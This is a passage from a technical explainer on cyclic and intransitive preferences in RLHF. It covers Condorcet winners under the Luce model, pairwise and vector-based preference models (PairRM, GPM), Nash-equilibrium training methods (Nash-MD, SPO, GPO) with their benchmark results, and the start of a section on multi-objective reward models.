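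Later experiments have produced cycles with other gambles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based theirs on a paradox in probability. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. For some of their lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle was the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice.

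Individual cycles therefore seem to be real but hard to find unless experimenters choose the options carefully. The evidence also comes mostly from gambles with two visible attributes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) cites Tversky as a reason to model cycles in preferences over language-model responses, but his experiments don't show how often annotators produce cycles when they compare texts.

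### Many responses and few annotators

A group's preferences can form cycles even if each member's preferences are consistent. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses, n, grows, assuming that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses and that the number of annotators, m, is fixed and at least three.

In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With three annotators and three responses, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (about 6%) produce a cycle. A more general version, the Luce model, gives each response a positive weight. An annotator fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place the same way from the responses that remain. The weights have fixed upper and lower bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly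 better than the others.

Under either version, the probability that there is no cycle falls exponentially with n. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to:

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up

With three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses halves the chance. With four or six annotators, it falls as 1/n. Liu and colleagues checked the rate by simulating panels of three to six annotators and 100 to 400 responses, running each setting a million times. One response had up to 1.65 times the weight of the others. The results matched the predicted rate, but the simulated annotators followed the Luce model, so the simulations test the mathematics, not whether real annotators behave this way.

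For any two responses, the Luce model is the same as Bradley-Terry, so a response with a weight of 1.65 beats one with a weight of 1 in 62% of comparisons. Across a large population, there are no cycles, and the response with the highest weight is the Condorcet winner. It usually fails to win in the simulations because the panel has only three annotators. With hundreds of rivals, there is very likely at least one that two of the three happen to prefer. The theorem is therefore about the majority preferences of small panels, and a reward model trained on data from many annotators could still find the right order.

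The assumption of bounded weights is plausible for a few hundred poems from the same policy, but not for answers to 17 × 24, where a correct answer should beat every wrong one. Real annotators' rankings also have more structure than the Luce model allows. Suppose annotators disagree only about the ideal length of a summary, and each prefers summaries closer to their own ideal. With an odd number of annotators and no ties, the median annotator's favourite then beats every other summary, however many there are. Large groups can also have a Condorcet winner in matters of taste. In a dataset based on 5,000 Japanese people's sushi preferences, described in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), it is medium-fatty tuna.

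### Cycles in votes on model outputs

Few studies have directly measured how often people's preferences among several responses to one prompt form cycles, partly because most preference datasets consist of isolated pairs. The closest evidence comes from public arenas, where people vote between the outputs of two models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines seven sets of such votes, covering text, images, video and search. All seven have a Condorcet winner, but strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley-Terry requires, fails in all seven, and weak stochastic transitivity fails in four.

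Some of the cycles are very weak, however. In one set of text-to-image votes, model B beats D with 52% of the votes, D beats C with 52% and C beats B with 51%, while the overall winner beats every other model with at least 60%. Gharat and colleagues don't test whether the cycles are statistically significant, and for three of the datasets they required only one comparison per pair of models. One of these three is from Chatbot Arena, where they find a cycle among three weak models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports the same cycle, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same 33,000 conversations. These cover 20 models, so each of the 190 possible pairs has only about 170 conversations on average, far too few to detect a 52% majority.

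Even a well-established cycle between models wouldn't prove a cycle between responses. Each percentage combines many prompts and voters, so one model might win on poems, another on code and a third on advice. Some studies count cycles among responses directly, but with language models as the judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), for example, reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model.

Developers may also discard cycles in human preferences as mistakes. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure how consistent annotators are when they compare generated text, assuming that they apply the same criteria throughout. But if an annotator judges one pair on accuracy and another on style, a cycle may reflect how they really choose. To find out how common such cycles are, researchers would need the same annotators to judge every pair among several responses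 to one prompt many times.

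## Models that compare two responses directly

A model can represent a cycle if it predicts each comparison separately instead of deriving it from rewards. Such a model estimates a general preference function, P(A beats B given the prompt). The only constraint is that P(A beats B) and P(B beats A) add up to 1, so the preference score for A over B is minus the score for B over A. The score for A over C doesn't have to follow from the scores for A over B and B over C. Fang and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry as giving up expressive power for economy. A general preference function is more expressive but less economical, so it needs another way to predict pairs that no annotator has compared.

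### Reading both responses at once

The simplest version is a classifier that reads both responses in one input. An early example is PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built in *LLM-Blender* to choose among 11 open language models' answers to the same prompt. The model that ranked first most often did so on only 21% of prompts, and many answers were close in quality. Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring answers one at a time can miss small differences that matter, such as a few words that make a short answer harmful.

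PairRanker takes the prompt followed by the two responses, with markers between them, so the network can relate any word in one response to any word in the other. It outputs a score for each response that is valid only for that pairing, and the first score minus the second is the model's confidence that the first response is better. Its training labels came from automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, not from people.

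PairRM, a reward model of the same kind with only 0.4 billion parameters, learned from a range of preference datasets instead, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024). Dong and colleagues themselves applied the approach to a larger language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They labelled the two responses A and B and trained the model to predict the letter of the better one. The preference probability is the model's probability for "A" divided by its total probability for "A" and "B". (Unlike a judge that writes out its reasoning, this model produces nothing but the letter.) They also trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same base on the same data, and tested both on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better:

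| Section of RewardBench | Bradley-Terry | Pairwise classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Chat-Hard (trick questions, subtle differences) | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain is in the reasoning section, which covers code and mathematics. A correct solution should beat a wrong one whoever is judging, so preference cycles are unlikely to explain the gain. It probably helps more that the model can compare both solutions and find the line where they differ.

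One drawback of this design is that the result depends on the order of the responses. A classifier might give A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first and 55% when it comes second. Both teams shuffled the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues say the output of such models remains highly asymmetric. Running both orders and averaging the preference scores, which gives 63% in this example, removes the problem but doubles the computation.

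Comparing every pair of responses also takes more computation. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of K. Comparing 16 poems in both orders takes 240 runs of the model, while a reward model that scores each poem separately needs 16. Comparing the 500 responses per prompt in the best-of-N experiments of Sun and colleagues would take 249,500 runs for each prompt.

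Jiang and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs only K − 1 comparisons: compare the current best response with the next one and keep the winner. If there is a Condorcet winner and the classifier predicts its wins correctly, the shortcut always finds it. But in a cycle of three poems, the last one to enter always wins, because it beats whichever of the first two survived. The result is therefore arbitrary in cycles, which a reward model can't represent. Jiang and colleagues got their best results by comparing every pair and adding up each response's confidence scores. This again gives each response a single number, and in an evenly balanced cycle all three numbers are equal.

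### Turning responses into vectors

The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids both costs. As in an ordinary reward model, a language model reads the prompt with one response at a time. Its last layer then outputs a vector with an even number of coordinates instead of a single reward. A fixed matrix combines any two of these vectors into a preference score. The matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that reflecting it across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry. The two-dimensional version has 0 and −1 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the score is:

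s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B gives b₁a₂ − b₂a₁, which is the same number with the opposite sign. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1, without any shuffling or averaging. A response's score against itself is zero.

For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A response therefore beats any other that is less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it and loses to any that is less than 180 degrees clockwise. Suppose three poems have vectors 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87).

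| Comparison | Calculation | Score | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 70% |
| B over C | (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 70% |
| C over A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 | 0.87 | 70% |

Each of the three poems beats the next in the cycle about 70% of the time, so the three probabilities add up to about 2.1. The sum can't exceed 2 if each person ranks the poems consistently, so even a mixture of people with different rankings couldn't produce this cycle.

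Bradley-Terry is the special case where the first coordinate is the reward and the second is always 1, so the score becomes r(A) − r(B). Poems with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have the vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). These points lie on a straight line to one side of the origin, so they can't form a cycle around it.

The language model runs only once per response, and each comparison then takes a few multiplications. Ranking responses by their average score doesn't require comparing every pair, because a response's average score against the others equals its score against their average vector. The drawback is that the language model never processes two responses together, and doing so may have helped the classifier with code and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues compare GPM only with Bradley-Terry, so it is unclear how much this drawback matters.

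### How much the vectors can represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k coordinates can reproduce any table of preference scores among k responses, provided that swapping two responses flips the sign of their score. In their construction, half of each vector identifies the response, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The other half contains the response's scores against the others, each divided by two. Combining two responses' vectors takes half of their score from each vector and adds the halves. They also prove that k coordinates are enough when k is even.

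The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist, but not that a language model will learn them from a dataset of isolated pairs. The models in the experiments also use only two to eight coordinates.

Two coordinates can fit any preferences among three responses, but not among larger sets. Bertrand and colleagues, who studied the same formula for players in games, prove that, borderline cases aside, it gives a single cycle that includes every player if the players' points surround the origin, and a fully consistent ranking otherwise. Two coordinates therefore can't represent three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. For the fourth to beat the other three, they would all have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, and responses within a half-turn can't form a cycle.

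Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and show that four coordinates are enough, with two representing the cycle and two representing the winner's lead. They also claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle can't be represented together with an overall winner. Their proof shows less than this, because it rules out a winner only for a particular choice of the cycle's vectors. With different vectors, four coordinates can represent both the cycle in their proof and a winner.

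In practice, Zhang and colleagues set the length of every vector to 1 to keep training stable. This alone would cap the score at 1 and the preference probability at 73%. Dividing every score by 0.1 raises the cap and changes the 70% in the cycle above to 99.98%. A small added network also uses the prompt to compute a separate scale for each pair of coordinates.

With only one pair of coordinates, the scale changes how strong the preferences are but not which response wins. Ignoring the division by 0.1, a scale of 0.8 turns the 70% cycle into the 67% cycle of the three readers who ranked the goldfish poems differently. With more pairs, the scales can change the winner. Suppose the first pair of coordinates favours A by 0.6 and the second favours B by 0.4. If both scales are 1, A wins by 0.2, but if the prompt halves the first scale, B wins by 0.1.

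Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pairs of coordinates may represent qualities such as helpfulness or style, which matter more for some prompts than others. Their experiments don't test this interpretation. The scales depend only on the prompt, not the annotator, so the model predicts the same preference probability for two annotators with opposite tastes.

### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether GPM could learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which, for example, A was more honest than B, B more truthful than C, and C more helpful than A. They recorded each comparison only as an overall preference, leaving out which rating had decided it. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each.

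Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on each of the four datasets, using a base model with 2 billion parameters and 50 passes through the data. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same datasets. GPM got 100% right on all four, while Bradley-Terry got 50% on one and 62% to 63% on the others. The researchers compare Bradley-Terry's results to random guessing, but no ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a model that ranks responses could score at most 67% on complete cycles.

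The result shows that GPM can learn cyclic preferences, not only represent them. No person expressed these preferences, so the result isn't evidence that people have cyclic ones. Each rating alone gives a consistent order, and the cycles arise only because the rating that decides the preference changes from pair to pair. Every set of three responses was also chosen to form a cycle, so a model could learn to infer the result of one comparison from the other two without learning anything about why people prefer a response.

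Zhang and colleagues also give two examples meant to show that preferences can cycle without a change of criterion. In one, three responses (A, B and C) describe an arts centre in Mississippi. Some evaluators might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it discusses the right institution, and C to A because it is more thorough. But these evaluators are hypothetical, and they use a different criterion for each comparison. The actual ratings don't produce a cycle by any obvious rule. C has the highest total and beats each of the other two on more ratings than it loses.

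Huang and colleagues built similar datasets with a fourth response that beats the three in the cycle. GPM with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. With four coordinates, it first learned to recognise the overall winner and then began to learn the cycle.

### Results on ordinary preference data

Zhang and colleagues also trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With a base model of 2 billion parameters, GPM averaged 82.3% and Bradley-Terry 74.9%, a gain of 7.4 points. With 8 billion parameters, the gain was only 1.3 points. The smaller GPM gained about 12 points on each of the two chat sections but nothing on safety, and the larger one did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry on reasoning. Both GPM averages come from whichever of four vector lengths scored highest on RewardBench, which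 makes GPM look somewhat better than it would on new data.

Huang and colleagues retrained both models on a version of the same dataset, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes:

| Base model and study | Bradley-Terry | GPM with two coordinates | Best GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, original | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| 2 billion parameters, retrained | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
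| 8 billion parameters, original | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, retrained | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

For the smaller base, the gain with two coordinates falls from 5.5 points to 1.2, mainly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model is 4.9 points better than the original one. It may be better because Huang and colleagues divided the scores by 0.1 for every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues mention this setting only for GPM. The retraining didn't include vectors with six or eight coordinates, which had given the best results in the original study. It also isn't a fully independent test, since Huang and colleagues used the GPM code and were proposing a rival model. The comparison between GPM and Bradley-Terry is still informative, because neither was their own model.

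GPM and Bradley-Terry scored almost the same on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which the model must pick valid answers from sets of usually four. With the smaller base model, Bradley-Terry averaged 55.9%, while GPM averaged 55.3% with two coordinates and 56.4% with four. With the larger base model, the best average for each was 70.1%.

The rival model adds a Bradley-Terry reward to GPM's score:

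s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + GPM score

A response that is better than all the others can then win through a high reward, while the vectors represent any cycle among the rest. This hybrid had the highest average on RewardBench 2, at 57.6% with the smaller base and 71.0% with the larger one, but it led the better of the other two models by only about 1 point. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on prompts with several equally valid answers, but with the larger base its lead there is only one prompt out of 102.

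### Cycles or a more flexible output

RewardBench can't show whether GPM's gains come from representing cyclic preferences. Its test items are separate pairs, and a good enough reward could order them all correctly. RewardBench 2 compares valid answers with invalid ones, so a consistent order exists by design. A higher score on either benchmark shows that a model predicts new comparisons better, which it could do without representing any cycles.

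Extra coordinates can also help when preferences are transitive. In the earlier example of a consistent order with inconsistent odds, the preference scores are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and only 0.4 for A over C. No set of rewards can reproduce these scores, but GPM can, using vectors at about 0, 78 and 157 degrees and a scale of 1.02. The preferences don't form a cycle because all three vectors lie within half a turn.

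The hybrid model might seem to settle the question because it has separate transitive and cyclic parts. Huang and colleagues base it on a result from game theory, by which any table of preference scores splits into two parts in exactly one way. The transitive part comes from giving each response a reward equal to its average score against the whole set, including a zero against itself. The cyclic part is whatever remains. For the three poems, the split is:

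| Comparison | Preference score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.93 | −0.53 |

The cyclic part is large even though the preferences contain no cycle, because it measures how far the scores are from adding up. A cycle appears only if the cyclic part outweighs the transitive part. The trained hybrid doesn't separate the two parts cleanly. If the vectors represented only the cyclic part, they should average to zero, but in one of the smaller models they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests the vectors also contain some ordinary ranking information.

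Evidence from games also suggests that flexibility could be enough. Bertrand and colleagues fitted the two-coordinate formula to results from real games, including chess and StarCraft II, and it predicted new match-ups better than a single rating did. Their paper's title describes such games as "transitive, not additive", which could also be true of preferences between responses.

A more direct test would be to train GPM with two coordinates but force the second one to be positive. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any transitive version of the formula can take this form. The score can then be rewritten as:

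s(A over B) = a₂b₂ × (a₁/a₂ − b₁/b₂)

Each response has a reward, a₁/a₂, and a weight, a₂. The response with the higher reward is always favored, so cycles are impossible, but the weights let the odds vary in ways that Bradley-Terry can't match. If this restricted model did as well as the unrestricted one, cycles would not be needed to explain the gain. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report this comparison.

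## What to optimise when no response beats all others

RLHF trains a policy to maximise a reward, but no reward agrees with every majority when preferences form a cycle. Suppose poem A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. The fitted rewards are equal, so training leaves the starting model's mix of poems unchanged. If A's share against B rises to 70%, A gets a slightly higher reward than the others. With a weak enough penalty for leaving the starting model, the policy then writes almost only A, although two thirds of people still prefer C to A. If B's share against C had risen instead, the policy would write almost only B.

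Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that even when preferences contain no cycle, a policy with a higher average reward can lose most comparisons with another. Suppose one policy always writes poems with a reward of 0, while a second writes a poem with a reward of 10 a third of the time and one with a reward of −2 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2, but under Bradley-Terry it wins only 41% of comparisons with the first. A policy that always wrote the best poem would do best on both average reward and win rate, so the two objectives conflict only when no such policy is available.

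### Beating a fixed opponent

One substitute for the reward is the win rate against some other policy, such as the starting model. IPO, which replaces log-odds with preference probabilities, optimises this win rate. But a response's win rate against a fixed opponent is a single number, so it works like a reward, and without a penalty the optimal policy again puts all its probability on one response unless there is a tie.

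In a cycle, the best response depends on the opponent. If the opponent writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the win rates are 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C, so the best reply is to write C every time. If developers then make each new best reply the next opponent, the best reply becomes B, then A, then C again.

### The minimax winner

The alternative is to look for a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

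maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. This is a game between two policies, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example with a cycle. Counting a tie as half a win, the row player's results are:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
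| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, while one who chooses each move with equal probability scores half on average against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. No strategy can guarantee more than half, because the opponent could copy it. Equal mixing is therefore the solution. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

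*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes preferences between responses as the same kind of table, with preference probabilities in the cells. The solution, called the minimax winner or von Neumann winner, always exists, even when no single response beats all the others. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to voting theory from the 1960s onwards.

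If the three majorities in a cycle differ in size, each poem's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. When A beats B with 70% and the other majorities stay at 67%, the solution is 31% A, 31% B and 38% C. A's extra votes against B raise C's probability because they make A a better choice for an opponent, and C beats A. The mixture changes only slightly, whereas the reward-maximising policy went from the starting mixture to writing almost only A. No policy that fully maximises a reward could produce these proportions from an even start, because it would either choose one poem or split equally between tied ones.

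### Which responses the equilibrium includes

Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie exactly and there is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium is to write that response every time. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses, all from the Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. For example, if three poems beat one another in a cycle and each beats a fourth, the policy never writes the fourth.

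However, a response in the Smith set may have no place in the equilibrium mixture. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. D loses to B and C but is also in the Smith set because it beats A. The equilibrium gives A, B and C a third each and D nothing, since D wins only 44% of comparisons with that mixture.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far these guarantees depend on using the preference probability as the payoff. They replace each probability t with a payoff Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set for all preferences exactly when:

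- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t
- Ψ(t) is less than Ψ(1/2) whenever t is less than 1/2

Both the probability and the log-odds meet these conditions, but the choice between them affects how often each response appears at equilibrium. If A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, C makes up 71% of responses at equilibrium with probabilities as the payoff and 85% with log-odds.

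Finding a Condorcet winner requires even less. It is enough for a learned preference model to predict correctly which response the majority prefers in every pair, however inaccurate its percentages are, and to give 50% when comparing a response with itself. To guarantee responses from the Smith set, its probabilities for A over B and B over A must also add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use don't ensure this, including the pairwise classifier of Jiang and colleagues. Averaging the predictions from both orders would fix this, and GPM satisfies the condition by design.

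### Training towards the equilibrium

Most methods let the policy play against itself. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy can take both roles because both players face the same game. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several responses, compares them, and rewards each one by the share of the others it beats, so the reward changes as the policy changes. Suppose C beats A and B beats C. If the policy produces A too often, C wins more often and becomes more common, which then favours B.

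The policy may keep cycling in this way and never converge. SPO's guarantee covers the average of all the policies during training, not the last one. Suppose successive policies output only A, then only C, then only B. Each loses two thirds of its comparisons with the next, but their average is the equilibrium.

This happened in one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences that formed a cycle around a circle, so that each position lost to those just ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position moved round the full circle. The average covered every direction, as the minimax winner should, but a developer who stopped training would get a robot that favoured one direction. In a simpler test with three options and three groups of people, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a reward model usually led the policy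 to a single option. Neither experiment involved language models.

Storing and sampling from hundreds of old language models would be expensive, so Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm whose last policy converges. Their approach, Nash learning from human feedback, penalises both players for drifting from the starting model:

P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, start) + τ × KL(π′, start)

This game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive τ. At each step, the Nash-MD algorithm makes responses more likely if they beat an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that if the policy stores a separate probability for each response, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, though training could converge faster.

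Munos and colleagues then adapted the algorithm to neural networks and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best of 14 models trained against a mixture of its current self and the starting model, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model. It beat each of the other 13, including pure self-play (59%) and ordinary RLHF (60%). The model that trained only against the fixed starting model lost to every other trained model. It also had the lowest win rate against the starting model, 94%, although it was trained to beat that model. Munos and colleagues don't present these results as evidence that their approach is better than RLHF, because the reward model and the preference model may have differed in quality and they did little tuning.

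They also argue that a preference model is easier to reuse over several rounds of training because, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, the probabilities it learns don't depend on which pairs are in the dataset. In practice, the model can still be inaccurate on responses that differ from its training data.

Later work has improved the convergence results, though faster convergence doesn't make the equilibrium itself more desirable. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an "optimistic" update, which uses the previous step to anticipate the next one and so dampens the circling. After an initial phase, the last policy approaches the equilibrium of the original game without a penalty, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. This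 is a demanding condition for a language model, because a single response that loses to everything in the Smith set, such as a blank page, violates it. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites several other methods that aim for convergence of the last policy, including Iterative Nash Policy Optimization and an extragradient method.

### General Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues use their GPM in a self-play method called General Preference Optimization (GPO). In each round, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model gives each one an average preference score against the whole group. The policy then moves towards:

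new probability ∝ old probability × e^(average score / β)

GPO closely follows SPPO, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that uses win rates instead of preference scores. Both methods also work with a Bradley-Terry model. With that model, GPO's average score for a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, so GPO becomes ordinary reward training. Comparing policies trained with each kind of model therefore tests whether the more general preference model produces better ones.

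The policy was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in every run, and the preference models had 2 or 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length. After three rounds, the results were:

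| Method and model size | Preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length relative to untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 23.3% | 23.1% | 1.00 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.1% | 40.0% | 1.09 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | GPM | 45.6% | 36.1% | 1.28 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | 0.99 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | GPM | 41.6% | 39.5% | 1.22 |
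| GPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 44.2% | 42.2% | 1.10 |
| GPO, 2 billion | GPM | 48.3% | 37.7% | 1.32 |
| GPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1.01 |
| GPO, 8 billion | GPM | 41.5% | 39.0% | 1.66 |

Training helped a great deal with either preference model. GPM led to a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons, which covered both methods, both sizes and all three rounds, but it always led to longer responses too. Its length-controlled win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. GPO beat SPPO in every run with the 2-billion-parameter model but fell slightly behind in the third round with the larger models.

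GPM seems more likely to be rewarding length itself, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better at recognising thorough answers, which would naturally be longer. When they adjusted GPO's updates for response length, the length-controlled win rates after one round were 45.6% for GPM and 45.5% for Bradley-Terry (with GPT-4o mini as the judge). On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the policy with the longest responses scored 7.5 after its third round, compared with 8.0 for the untrained policy and 8.3 for the equivalent Bradley-Terry run.

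These benchmarks judge one response per prompt, so they can't show whether a policy mixes responses in the theoretically optimal proportions. GPO's convergence theorem also covers only the average policy over many rounds, but the experiments tested individual policies from the first three rounds.

### Does a mixed policy respect minorities?

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences because, when there is no Condorcet winner, it trains the model to give several different responses. Fully optimised RLHF would usually train the model to give only one. Their comparison assumes that the penalty for moving away from the starting model is close to zero. With an ordinary penalty, RLHF also produces a mixture of responses.

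Mixing also doesn't give each person what they prefer. The three readers in the earlier example each had a consistent ranking, but together their rankings formed a cycle. Under equal mixing, each reader gets their favourite poem a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would give one reader their favourite, another their least favourite and the third their middle choice, so mixing shares out the disappointment fairly but doesn't reduce the total.

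When there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy may ignore a minority's preferences entirely. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two people rank three responses A, B, C and three others rank them C, A, B. C beats both rivals by three votes to two, so the Nash policy always outputs C, the last choice of two of the five people. Bradley-Terry gives A the highest reward, and a policy that always output A would give those two people their first choice and the other three their second. Liu and colleagues count this example against RLHF because RLHF misses the Condorcet winner, but the minority would be better off with RLHF. The example also contradicts Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that the minimax winner never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy.

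Even when the policy mixes responses, the proportions depend on the margins between responses and needn't match the sizes of the groups. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. When the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the response favoured by the smallest group gets a probability of 35%, while the favourite of one of the larger groups gets 30%.

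One could instead ask for a policy that matches people's preferences, so that if 51% prefer A to B, it writes A 51% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, this means making each response's probability proportional to e^r. RLHF does this with β = 1 if the starting model writes every response equally often. Shi and colleagues study versions of the game whose payoff is a smooth function of the preference between two responses, with the same function for every pair and any number of responses. They prove that no such payoff makes the matching policy the unique equilibrium in every case. A payoff that also depends on the total number of possible responses can, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

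Matching also satisfies fewer people on average. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, always writing A gives 80% of people the poem they prefer. Writing A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time gives only 68% of them the one they prefer, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The minority's chance of getting their preferred poem rises from zero to 20%, while the majority's falls from 100% to 80%. To satisfy both groups every time, the policy would need to know which group the user belongs to, but the preference game removes that information by averaging over users.

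## Models that score several objectives

Pairwise preference models still learn only from choices, which don't record the strength of a preference or the reason for it. Ratings on several qualities, or objectives, contain more of this information. For the HelpSteer dataset, about 200 people in the United States rated roughly 35,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback is larger, but its ratings come from GPT-4.

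Developers often turn such ratings into comparisons to train an ordinary reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, object that this discards information, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The Bradley-Terry loss then pushes equally to widen both reward gaps. If people had compared the responses directly, they would probably have disagreed more about the close pair, and its fitted gap would have been smaller. Converted ratings contain no such disagreement, since the response with the higher rating always wins.

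Ratings still have the drawback that annotators use the scale differently. A single rater such as GPT-4 avoids this problem, but the reward model may then learn that rater's biases.

A multi-objective reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves. Training minimises the squared error:

loss = sum over objectives of (predicted score − rating)²

The ratings fix the zero point and the scale, so developers can compare scores across prompts, which Bradley-Terry rewards don't allow. But best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning still need a single number, so developers combine the scores using a rule called a scalarisation. The simplest is a weighted sum, which requires a way to set the weights.

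### How ArmoRM works

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on a Bradley-Terry reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained from Llama 3 8B. They froze this backbone, so later training did not change how it represents a prompt and response.

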